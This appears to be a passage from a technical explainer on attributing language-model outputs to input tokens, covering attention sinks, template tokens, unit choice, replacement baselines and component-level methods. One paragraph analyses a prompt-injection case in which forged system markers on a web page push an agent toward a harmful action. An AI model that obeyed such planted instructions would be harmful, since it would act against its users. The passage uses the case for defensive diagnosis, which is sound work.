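The gradient can be much more extreme than the attention weight, because every later position that attends to a token adds to the gradient at that token's value vector. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) measured this in two versions of Pythia-410M, a small research model. One version had a gate that multiplies each attention output by learned numbers between 0 and 1, so a head can suppress its output without a sink.

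| Measure for the first token | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention it receives | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Gradient at its value vector, relative to the average of other positions | 25.4 | 5.7 |

Without the gate, a token with about 8% of the attention had a gradient 25 times the average. However, these measurements are gradients of the training loss at value vectors inside the model, not attribution scores for a target at the input. Multiplying such a gradient by a value vector close to zero may give a small score, as in the three-token example. The measurements are a reason to distrust maps that show only the gradient, but we can't tell from them how gradient times input would rank the start token.

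Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give a start token a high score for yet another reason. Suppose two prompt words p and q affect the logit only if the start token b is in place:

f = b × (p + 2q)

Both methods divide each product equally, so b receives 1.5, p receives 0.5 and q receives 1. The start token gets half of the attribution, although it doesn't favour any particular answer. This may partly explain Nguyen's 36%, since an all-zero baseline sets the start token to zero along with everything else.

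### How much a model depends on its start token

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a fixed start token, then tested them on text with and without one. The third column shows the percentage of attention heads with a sink on the first token, defined here as an average attention weight of at least 30% on that token.

| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
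|---|---|---|---|
| Start token always first | start token and text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Start token always first | text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No start token | boundary token and text | 65% | 2.69 |
| No start token | text only | 65% | 2.70 |

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so in the model always trained with a start token, removing that token lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1,900. In the other model, the attention sink forms on whatever token is first, so removing the start token makes almost no difference. An ablation score for the start token can therefore be very large or close to zero on any prompt, depending on how the developer trained the model.

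Removing the start token also changes how strongly other tokens affect the model. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model's internal representations without the start token. They argue that models learn attention sinks to limit this spread, because repeated mixing between tokens would otherwise make their representations too similar. If an analyst deletes the start token before scoring the prompt, some words may therefore look more influential than they are in normal use.

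### Whether sinks are empty

Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives very high attention but contains little information. Some researchers therefore treat sinks as noise, while others have found that sinks contain information or that performance falls without them.

Several results support the first view. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) concludes that sinks form regardless of a token's meaning, and finds that a sink's value vector varies much less than those of other tokens. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that put the most weight on the start token. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

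Heavier pruning did more damage. At 25% pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. The heads seem to matter more for predicting exact words than for choosing among given answers. Attribution scores usually explain the probability of exact words, so the accuracy figures understate what an attribution analysis would lose.

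These results are compatible with the damage that Barbero and colleagues found. Removing the whole head in the three-token example lowers the output by 0.35, while removing only the start token raises it by 1.40. Sok and colleagues likewise note that the start token can matter to a model even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process audio and video. Their attention sinks had small but clearly structured keys and values. Setting the keys' dominant dimension to zero reduced attention to the sinks and lowered performance on two benchmarks. However, a key determines only how much attention a token receives, and the value determines what the head passes on. The experiment therefore shows that these models need tokens that absorb spare attention, but it is weaker evidence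 that the sinks hold information about the input.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* tested whether the topic of a text could be read from individual positions. At the positions that received the most attention, accuracy was no better than chance. This was inevitable for a start token because, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*, it never receives any information about the prompt. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

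In an unmodified model, the start token carries no information about the prompt. Zhu and colleagues changed this by letting the start token attend to the whole prompt at one layer. In four vision-language models, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The attention sink also weakened, and attention shifted towards the content of the prompt. Later tokens can evidently use information from the start token.

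Sinks in other positions or other kinds of models may contain more information. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sinks in image encoders hold coarse information about the foreground or background. An image patch can usually attend to every other patch, so a sink can gather this information from the whole image.

The evidence suggests that the start token of an ordinary chat model contains no information about the prompt, but that the model may still depend on it to control its attention heads. A model doesn't generally need this dependence to perform well. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable, and Qwen3-Next has adopted the design. A share such as Nguyen's 36% could be quite different in a gated model.

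### Why the layer matters

The input embedding of a template token is the same in every prompt. If two questions get different answers in the same template, the template's embeddings can contribute to the difference only by interacting with the words that changed.

Markers that follow the user's text can attend to it, so their hidden states, the vectors that represent them at later layers, differ from prompt to prompt. The start token's hidden states never differ, and neither do those of any other fixed opening. If every conversation starts with the same system prompt, for example, all hidden states before the user's first word are identical across conversations.

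The clearest case is the marker that opens the model's turn, which is often the last token before the answer. In that case, the model computes the first word of the answer from this token's final hidden state, so an analysis of final hidden states must give the marker all the attribution for that word, including the question's contribution. An analysis of input embeddings may give the marker very little, so a reader needs to know which layer was analyzed to interpret either score.

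Hidden states also vary in size. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the start token and the first newline have hidden states hundreds of times larger than the median token's. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the hidden state, which could inflate these tokens' scores. But the model rescales hidden states before each layer, which shrinks the gradient for large ones, so the net effect on the score isn't obvious without measuring it.

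### Four ways to handle special tokens

The options are the same as for a generated prefix, but special tokens make some of them riskier.

| Treatment | Suitable use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and report as a separate group | checking how much of the attribution falls on the template | large scores can make all the words look unimportant in a heatmap |
| Hide and renormalise | reading the order of the words | the word shares look larger than they are |
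| Hold fixed | finding out what the user's words add within this template | the words also receive the credit for their interactions with the template |
| Delete | testing whether the model needs the token | the model may no longer work normally |

When the template tokens are hidden in Nguyen's measurement, the remaining shares sum to 0.64. Renormalising divides each of them by this total, so the question's share rises from 25% to 39% even though none of its scores has changed. The ranking of the remaining groups stays the same.

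Renormalised shares can also hide differences between models. Suppose a gated model puts 6% on template tokens and 37% on the question. Its renormalised share for the question is 37/94, or 39%, the same as in Nguyen's model, even though the share on template tokens is six times as high in one model as in the other.

The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the analyst renormalises once, after adding up all the scores. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) instead renormalises before averaging. The paper measures cross-attention in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Cross-attention lets the half of the model that writes the translation read the source sentence. The token that ends the source sentence received about 83% of this attention on average across four African languages, and content tokens received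 about 12%. The researchers set the weights of special tokens, language tags and 32 punctuation marks to zero, then renormalised the remaining weights separately at every step, layer and head.

This can reverse the order of two words. Suppose words a and b receive these weights at two steps:

| | Sink | a | b | a, renormalised | b, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
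| Step 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Word b gets more attention than word a in the original weights, but a ranks higher after each step is renormalised. This is because renormalisation makes step 1 count as much as step 2, although the head put very little attention on either word at step 1.

Mutisya and Mugane support their filter by showing that attention looks more even afterwards. Its cosine similarity to a uniform distribution rose from 36.7% to 70.7% when the model read a reference translation. Most of this increase is probably an arithmetic effect of the filtering. For example, if the end token in a 22-token sentence receives 83% of the attention and the other 21 tokens share the rest equally, the similarity is 26% with the end token and 100% without it, regardless of what the end token does in the model.

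The filter may also discard useful information. The encoder in this type of model attends in both directions, so the end token can contain information about the whole sentence. Ferrando and colleagues also found that attention to the source's last token can be a sign that a translation model is relying on the words it has already generated. An analyst investigating a hallucinated translation would therefore want to keep the 83%.

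For most questions about a user's words, it is best to hold the template fixed. The start token keeps its real embedding in every run, so the attention sink can form as usual while the words vary. With Integrated Gradients, this also avoids the part of the path where the start token is nearly blank. Since a fixed template gets no score, the analyst should also run the method once with all tokens eligible and report the template's share of the attribution.

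### When a marker is the object of the question

Some questions are about the template itself, such as whether a model follows an instruction because of its wording or because it is in the system prompt. Holding the template markers fixed would make these questions impossible to answer.

An all-zero embedding is a poor baseline for the system markers, because it removes the turn's structure instead of changing the speaker. It is better to keep the text the same and replace the system markers with user markers. The difference in the response's log-probability then measures how much the system role adds to the instruction's effect. If the instruction also moves, the difference includes any effect of its new position.

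The same approach works for a suspected attack. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a malicious instruction between forged system markers. If the log-probability of the harmful action is −0.5 with the markers and −3.0 with ordinary brackets in their place, the markers raise the probability by a factor of e²·⁵, or about 12. An attribution map that hid special tokens would show only the words of the instruction, so the developer might filter those words instead of the markers.

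Language tags are a similar case in translation. NLLB-200 takes one tag at the start of the source and another at the start of the translation, and the second tag sets the output language. Cross-attention covers only the source, so a cross-attention map can't score the second tag. Varying that tag directly is a better way to investigate why a translation came out in the wrong language.

A special token can also be the target of attribution. To find out why a model stopped too early, an analyst can explain the end token's logit, with both the prompt and the generated prefix eligible. The cause could be an instruction in the prompt to be brief or a generated sentence that already sounded complete.

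### Skipping punctuation

Some tools and studies exclude punctuation along with special tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* is inconsistent about this. Its description of the method lists punctuation among the skip tokens, which the method holds fixed while it varies the others and leaves out when it compares two sets of scores. But the list in the appendix contains only markers and formatting tokens. According to the appendix, punctuation remains eligible in the main experiments because it may reflect how the model has learned to reason.

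Leaving template markers out of such comparisons is sensible, because they can make two maps look similar even when their rankings of the words are unrelated. Suppose a prompt has 20 template tokens and 20 words, and both maps rank all the template tokens above all the words. Even if the order within each group is random, the rank correlation between the maps averages 0.75.

Excluding punctuation is harder to justify, because it often changes the meaning. The point in "3.5" and the minus sign in "−17" can determine the answer to a maths problem, and a missing bracket can cause a model to rewrite a line of code. Quotation marks may indicate where a document ends and an instruction begins. Deleting such a mark changes the prompt, and hiding its score can remove the correct explanation from the attribution map.

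A fixed list of marks also identifies sinks poorly. In Mistral-7B, only the first newline has an unusually large hidden state. In NLLB-200, punctuation received only 2.5% to 3.4% of the cross-attention, so removing it does little to correct for the sink. A list of special tokens or punctuation marks would also miss the first few dozen tokens of a document, which, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, can take up spare attention in Mistral-7B whether or not they are relevant to the current prediction.

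Looking for sinks in the model being analysed is more reliable. One criterion that Su and colleagues describe flags tokens whose total received attention is far above the average, in one study by a factor of 1,000. A token that receives the same high attention across several unrelated prompts is probably a sink, while a comma or full stop that stands out in only one prompt may be worth scoring there.

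## Tokens, words, sentences or documents as the unit

An analyst who has decided which text is eligible still has to divide it into units. "Bilbao" in the museum example could be one feature, two features if the tokeniser splits it into "Bil" and "bao", or part of a sentence scored as a whole. These divisions can give different scores even if the model, the text and the method stay the same.

### Splitting a word into tokens

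Suppose the logit of "Guggenheim" rises by 6 if the prompt contains both "Bilbao" and "museum", and doesn't rise if either word is missing. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among its features, so each word gets 3. Now the analyst scores tokens instead. "Museum" is one token, "Bilbao" is two, and the model recognises the city only if it reads both of them:

f = 6 × Bil × bao × museum

Each of the three tokens gets a score of 2, so the total for "Bilbao" rises from 3 to 4 and the score for "museum" falls from 3 to 2, although the model behaves as before.

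Splitting can also lower a word's total. If either half of "Bilbao" is enough for the model to recognise the city, the formula becomes

f = 6 × museum × (Bil + bao − Bil × bao)

and each half gets only 1, while "museum" gets 4.

| How the analyst divides "Bilbao" | Total for "Bilbao" | Score of "museum" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 3 | 3 |
| Two tokens, and the model needs both | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Two tokens, and either is enough | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
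| Two tokens, and only the first matters | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 |

If a word is split into k tokens that the model needs together, the word receives k/(k + 1) of the credit it shares with "museum". A five-token name would get 5/6 of that credit. Rare names tend to have more tokens than common words, and this alone can make them look more influential in a token-level analysis.

The token scores are guaranteed to sum to the word's own Shapley value only if the word doesn't interact with anything outside it. If "Bilbao" raised the logit by 6 whether or not "museum" was present, the word would score 6 and its two tokens would score 3 each. Leave-one-out token scores wouldn't sum to the word's score even in this case, because each token would get the full 6, for a total of 12.

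Integrated Gradients behaves differently because it moves all tokens from the baseline to the input together. A word's score is always the sum of its tokens' scores, whether the analyst groups the tokens before or after the calculation. In the example where the model needs both tokens, Integrated Gradients gives the word a score of 4, while the word-level Shapley value is 3, even though both calculations are correct.

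An analyst can make Shapley values agree across levels by dividing the credit in two stages, first among the words and then among the tokens within each word. "Bilbao" keeps its score of 3, and each of its two tokens gets 1.5. The result, which game theorists call the Owen value, still depends on which tokens someone chooses to group together.

### Two copies of a fact

Suppose two sentences, a and b, both place the museum in Bilbao, and either is enough to raise the logit by 6:

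f = 6 × (a + b − a × b)

Each sentence has a Shapley value of 3, but deleting one of them leaves f unchanged and deleting both lowers it to 0. Neither deletion changes f by 3, so the score doesn't predict the effect of removing a sentence.

The scores shrink as the number of copies grows. The last column of this table gives the weights of a linear surrogate with a constant term, fitted to all combinations of present and absent sentences.

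| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Linear surrogate, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

A copy's surrogate weight is 6 times the probability that all the other copies are absent, which halves with each extra copy. If a search assistant retrieves ten articles that repeat the same agency report, the fact that determined the answer could rank below a minor detail that appears only once.

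Merging the copies into one unit restores the full 6 with every method in the table. A unit doesn't have to be continuous text, so an analyst can group all the sentences that state the same fact, even across documents. But the analyst has to find those sentences first, and near-copies may differ in a detail that the model used.

### What coarse units hide and fine units scatter

A sentence's score is the net effect of its parts. Suppose a review says "The hotel is cheap but noisy", where "cheap" raises the log-probability of a recommendation by 3 and "noisy" lowers it by 3. The sentence scores 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence about the colour of the curtains. A sentence-level score also doesn't show which part of the sentence mattered, as with the sentence that gave both Anna's age and her city.

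Fine units have the opposite problem. A sentence with a total score of 6 may spread its credit over twelve tokens at 0.5 each, while a single word elsewhere scores 1. That word then outranks every token in the sentence, and a list of the top five tokens might omit the sentence entirely. Summing the token scores makes the ranking depend on sentence length. A sentence of 30 tokens with a total of 6 ranks above one of 5 tokens with a total of 3, but the shorter sentence ranks first by average score per token (0.6 against 0.2). Either ranking can be reasonable if the reader knows which one is being used.

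### Phrases from syntax, refined where the scores are high

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that first scores sentences or paragraphs. It then splits a few high-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of large and small units.

The phrases come from a dependency parse, a tree that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The program cuts the tree into branches of at most ten words, then rejoins pieces that belong together, such as a preposition and its noun. In one of the paper's examples, "Born and raised in Houston she rose to fame in the late 1990s" becomes "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and "she rose to fame in the late 1990s". Keeping "in Houston" together prevents a split between the two words from affecting the scores. Punctuation, template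 markers and system prompts aren't eligible, and neither is the question in question-answering tasks.

MExGen removes a unit by dropping it from the text. Leave-one-out needs one model run per unit. C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes at most two or three units at a time, needs roughly five to ten. At ten runs per unit, a document of 20 sentences with 20 words each takes 4,000 runs to score by word and 200 to score by sentence. Splitting the two highest-scoring sentences into words then gives 58 units (18 sentences and 40 words), which take another 580 runs, for a total of 780.

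The researchers compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a widely used tool that divides a text into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen did better on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Llama-3 on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where MExGen's C-LIME version scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. MExGen's simpler leave-one-out version also beat PartitionSHAP on the same seven combinations. This suggests that the choice of units contributed much of the gain, but doesn't prove it, because the two tools also compute their scores differently.

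This test also favours small units. Suppose a 20-token sentence in a 100-token text scores 4 because of one 4-token phrase. An analyst with sentence scores has to remove 20% of the text to get the full effect, while an analyst with phrase scores has to remove only 4%. The phrase map does better on the test, although the sentence's score was correct. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which kind of map they preferred. About 56% chose the map with mixed units and 44% the one with whole sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant.

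For the larger models, MExGen ranks the sentences by leave-one-out score and refines the top quarter. This first stage can miss the cases described above. The sentence about the cheap but noisy hotel scores 0, as does each of two sentences that state the same fact, so the method may never refine any of them. MExGen lets an analyst who suspects either problem choose by hand which sentences to refine.

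Refinement can also change how credit is divided between units. If "Bilbao" and "museum" are in different sentences and the method computes full Shapley values, splitting "Bilbao" moves credit from one sentence to the other, as in the first table. The refined sentence, already among the highest-scoring, may then look even more important. It is safer to compare whole sentences by their first-stage scores and use second-stage scores only to compare parts of the same sentence.

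### Sentences as sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) normally scores sources of a single type. In most of its experiments these are whole sentences, though they can also be documents, paragraphs or words. The method fits a linear surrogate to runs in which it deletes random subsets of the sources. Every subset is equally likely, so a typical run is missing about half of the sentences. The attributed quantity is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response.

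In one example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for ContextCite. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least 2, and usually found only a handful. Their count leaves out repeated facts, because removing one copy hardly changes the probability. Repetitive contexts may therefore depend on more sentences than the count suggests.

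In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. A linear formula fits such a case well. It fits less well when the text contains two copies of one fact and the true values are 0 with neither copy and 6 with either or both. The best linear fit then predicts 1.5 with neither copy, 4.5 with either one and 7.5 with both, so every prediction is off by 1.5. An analyst can therefore sometimes detect redundancy by comparing the formula's predictions with fresh runs of the model.

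ContextCite and C-LIME can also give the same two copies very different scores. ContextCite often removes both copies, so each gets a weight of about 3 before the LASSO penalty. C-LIME with a limit of two removals rarely removes both, because only one of the 1,225 possible pairs among fifty sentences contains both copies, so its scores for them stay close to zero.

The number of random subsets ContextCite needs depends on the task. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested different numbers in *TokenShapley*. On a simple task in which Llama-3 had to look up a value in a long list, ContextCite found the right entry in 83% of cases with 8 subsets and in all cases with 64. On real questions about Wikipedia pages, the share of correct sentences among its top five rose from 27% with 8 subsets to 33% with 64, and only to 34% with 256.

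### Choosing tokens as a set

In the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", the words "doctor" and "patient" are partly redundant, because if one is missing, the other still suggests it. Scoring each token separately can therefore give both words low scores. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the response to prompt tokens jointly. The first version of the method, *XPROMPT* (2024), looks for the k tokens that most reduce the probability of the original response when masked together.

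Trying every set is impractical, since a prompt of 100 tokens contains 161,700 sets of three. The search instead computes the gradients once and masks the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly tries swapping one masked token for an unmasked one, and keeps the swap if the probability of the response falls. Each attempted swap takes one run of the model.

When joint search chose three tokens to mask in each of a set of news texts, the probability of Llama 2's original response fell to 60% of its value on average. It fell only to 91% when the masked tokens were the three that scored highest under a leave-one-out method in Captum, a library of explanation tools. This comparison favours joint search, because the search optimises nearly the same number that the test measures. A fairer test compares the meaning of the original response with that of a new one the model writes after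 masking. On the news texts, the similarity was 0.84 after joint masking and 0.90 after masking Captum's tokens. With Vicuna, another model, the two were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.78.

Chang and colleagues also report about 15 seconds per prompt, against 19 to 30 minutes for Captum. They say Captum takes so long because it repeatedly generates new output. Leave-one-out on a fixed response needs only one run per token, so the gap probably has more to do with the implementation than with leave-one-out itself.

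Joint selection identifies which tokens belong to the set, but it doesn't divide the credit among them. It can also miss perfect duplicates. In the formula for two copies, the gradient for one copy is zero while the other is present, so the search is unlikely to start with either. Masking the first copy doesn't lower the probability, so the search rejects that swap and never masks both. "Doctor" and "patient" are easier to find because each has at least a small effect of its own. The set can also be too small. If a prompt states a fact four times, no set of three tokens can remove it.

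### Tracing a single keyword

Xiao and colleagues argue that a user should be able to ask about one keyword at a time. Their example is an answer about a migraine drug that mentions both how often migraines occur and a risk of liver damage. TokenShapley scores context tokens for a chosen keyword without deleting anything from the prompt.

The method stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it in the same sentence. To explain a keyword in the answer, it embeds the question and the answer up to that point and looks for the stored tokens with the most similar preceding text. A set of stored tokens has the value 1 if its nearest member is the same token as the keyword, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values divide this 1 among the stored tokens.

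Suppose the keyword is "1997", and the three nearest stored tokens, from nearest to farthest, are A ("1997"), B ("2000") and C (another "1997"). Any set that contains A has the value 1. Without A, the value is 1 only if C is present and B is not. Averaging each token's contribution over the six orders in which the tokens can be added gives A a score of 5/6, B a score of −1/6 and C a score of 1/3. B's score is negative because adding B can turn a correct match into a wrong one.

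If A and C are in the same sentence, TokenShapley adds their scores and gives the sentence 7/6. This sum is a workable way to rank sentences, but it isn't the sentence's Shapley value, which would be 1 if the sentence were treated as a single unit. B's value would then be 0.

TokenShapley calculates its scores from stored embeddings alone, so it doesn't need to run the language model for each subset. With one nearest neighbour, as in the experiments, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the context. But the scores describe the matching procedure, not how the language model produced its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds what supports it. TokenShapley is closer to the corroborative kind. In a MExGen example, a summary uses "motorway" where the article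 has "M54", a British motorway. MExGen links the two because removing "M54" changes the output. TokenShapley only matches identical tokens, so it can't attribute "motorway" to "M54".

On two datasets in which people had marked the passage behind each keyword, TokenShapley chose the right passage in 91–93% and 82–85% of cases. The paper claims an improvement of 11–23% over a rival method that compares hidden states, but this figure depends on the researchers' own rerun of that method. The advantage is about 2 percentage points on one dataset and 7 on the other when measured against the rival's originally published results, which the paper quotes for two of the three models. The researchers also removed the chosen sentences and measured how much the log-probability of Llama-3's summaries fell. It fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and by 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 subsets. This is what we would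 expect if TokenShapley is better at finding passages that support the output than passages that caused it.

### What takes the place of a removed unit

Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, though a "she" or "this" may no longer refer to anything. Deleting a word often breaks the sentence, and deleting part of a word can leave a different word. For example, deleting "Bil" from "Bilbao", where the article's museum is located, leaves "bao", a steamed bun. The smaller the unit, the more its score may reflect how the model responds to damaged text.

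A replacement can keep the sentence intact, but it changes the question. These invented log-probabilities for "Guggenheim" show how much:

| Text in place of "Bilbao" | Log-probability of "Guggenheim" | Score of "Bilbao" | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.0 | 2.5 | the effect of naming the city at all |
| "Venice" | −1.0 | 0.5 | the effect of naming Bilbao and not Venice |
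| "Paris" | −6.0 | 5.5 | the effect of naming Bilbao and not Paris |

The original log-probability is −0.5. Replacing the city with Venice hardly changes it, because Venice also has a Guggenheim museum, and an analyst who tried only that replacement might conclude that the city didn't affect the prediction. Replacing it with Paris makes other museums much more likely, which adds evidence against "Guggenheim" as well as removing the evidence for it. Neither result is a better estimate of the effect of deletion.

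A placeholder such as "[MASK]" avoids naming a rival city. BERT was trained with a mask token, but many chat models have no such token and process the placeholder as ordinary text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe deletion as a design choice and mention a placeholder as an alternative. The 2024 draft of the MExGen paper allowed a mask or text from a language model in place of a unit, while the 2025 version deletes the unit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had tried replacing units with words from BERT and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. If they judged the scores by deleting units, as in their main tests, the comparison favoured deletion.

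Filling a gap with a likely word can also put the removed information back. If the rest of the sentence says "the largest city in the Basque Country", the model may well fill in "Bilbao" again, and the word then scores zero. An analyst should therefore record the replacements and check whether they changed the meaning.

Replacement is particularly useful for repeated facts. If two sentences give 1997 as the year the museum opened, deleting one doesn't change the answer. Changing one to 1998 creates a contradiction, and the model has to give one year. If it answers 1998 when the first sentence is changed but 1997 when the second is changed, it relies more on the first. Neither the leave-one-out scores of zero nor the equal Shapley values could show this.

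## Features inside the model and stages of generation

In the museum example, the model connects Bilbao with the Guggenheim because training stored the association in its weights, the fixed numbers it uses in its calculations. An attribution method that scores only text can't credit this or any other stored knowledge, because the weights are the same in every run, including the baseline.

Suppose s stands for "Bilbao", w for the stored association, and the logit contains the term 6sw. If only text is eligible, "Bilbao" gets the full 6. If the method could also switch the association off, Shapley values would give 3 to each. A general tendency to name famous museums would be a term with w alone, which a text-only map leaves out because it is part of the starting value. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score for "Bilbao" whether the wrong name came from the article or from training.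 To separate the two, the analyst has to make parts of the model eligible.

### Seven sources of a token's probability

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt. They define a hallucination as content inconsistent with the retrieved text, which they assume to be relevant and correct. Earlier work explained such hallucinations as a conflict between the retrieved text and knowledge stored in the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time.

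TPA follows the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the target. After each component adds its output, the method converts the stream into a hypothetical probability:

Φ(h, y) = softmax(h × W) for token y

Here h is the residual stream, y is the target and W is the matrix that the model normally uses at the very end to produce logits. A component's contribution is the change in Φ when its output is added. These invented numbers are for a model with one layer:

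| Point in the calculation | Hypothetical probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After attention | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| After the feed-forward block | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| After the final normalisation | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The contributions always sum to the token's final probability, here 0.60, because the intermediate values cancel. In a real model, TPA adds up the contributions of all the attention and feed-forward blocks.

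The method then splits the attention part among four groups of text: the user's query, the retrieved text, the earlier generated tokens and the token at the current position. It first splits each layer's amount among the attention heads, in proportion to the exponential of each head's contribution to the target's logit. If two heads contribute 1.1 and 0, they get about 0.15 and 0.05 of the 0.20. It then splits each head's amount among the four groups, in proportion to the head's attention to each group. If the first head puts 60% of its attention on the retrieved text and the second puts 10% there, the retrieved text gets 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.095. The four groups, the initial embedding, the feed-forward blocks and the final normalisation make up the method's seven sources.

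The shares add up exactly to the total, but the way they are assigned is less reliable. Suppose one head raises the target's logit by 1, another lowers it by 3, and the target's probability falls as a result. The exponential rule assigns 98% of the fall to the head that supported the target. Splitting credit by attention weight also gives credit to attention sinks, whose value vectors add almost nothing. TPA counts every token from the first position onwards as part of the query, so a sink on a start token at that position would inflate the query's share.

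Scores also depend on the order of the components. If attention brings in "Bilbao" and the feed-forward block turns it into "Guggenheim", the probability rises only at the second step, so the feed-forward block gets all the credit for the interaction. A text-only analysis would give that credit to "Bilbao". A high feed-forward score therefore doesn't measure stored knowledge alone, because these blocks also process what attention has just retrieved from the prompt.

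The hypothetical probabilities may be inaccurate in the middle of the network. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) explains that middle layers represent information in a rotated form, which the final matrix can't decode properly without a correction for each layer. TPA doesn't apply this correction. These errors cancel in the total but shift credit between components.

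### What the seven sources add to hallucination detection

A high feed-forward score is normal for a word like "the" but may be suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore average the scores separately for each part of speech. Seven sources and 18 parts of speech give 126 numbers per response, and a classifier learns to recognise hallucinations from these numbers.

The table compares three detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of responses with labelled hallucinations. ReDeEP uses the conflict between stored knowledge and retrieved text, and Novo uses the size of attention heads' outputs. Each figure is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random correct one.

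| Model | ReDeEP | Novo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.821 |

TPA does better than ReDeEP on all three models, but the detectors differ in more than the number of sources, so the ablations are more informative. Leaving out the final normalisation, a source the older explanation does not include, lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 5.8% on Llama 3. Averaging over all words instead of by part of speech also lowered F1 in every combination of model and dataset, by 1.8–4.6% on RAGTruth.

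The same score can have opposite meanings in different models. A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals was a sign of hallucination in the smaller Llama 2 model and of accuracy in the larger one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a detector has to learn each model's patterns. Their results show that the seven scores carry information about hallucinations, but a developer can't tell from one token's scores why the model made a mistake.

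### Learned features as nodes in a graph

TPA gives all the feed-forward blocks a single score, which doesn't identify the knowledge they supplied. Scoring individual neurons would be more specific, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, instead uses a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoders in Cho and colleagues' experiment, it is trained to imitate the feed-forward blocks using learned features, which are easier to interpret. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only around a hundred are active at a typical token position.

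The result is an attribution graph with four types of nodes:

- the embeddings of the prompt tokens;
- the active learned features;
- error terms for what the transcoder misses;
- the logits of possible next tokens.

The value of the edge from one node to another is the source node's activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose a learned feature for famous art museums receives 2.4 from a "Bilbao" feature (activation 3, weight 0.8), 1.0 from a "museum" feature (activation 2, weight 0.5) and 0.6 from error terms. These add up to its total input of 4.0, so the edges account for all of it. The stored association between Bilbao and famous museums is now visible as the weight of 0.8.

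Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The attribution graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG". Prompt-token scores could show that these three words mattered, but not the intermediate steps.

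### What the error terms hold

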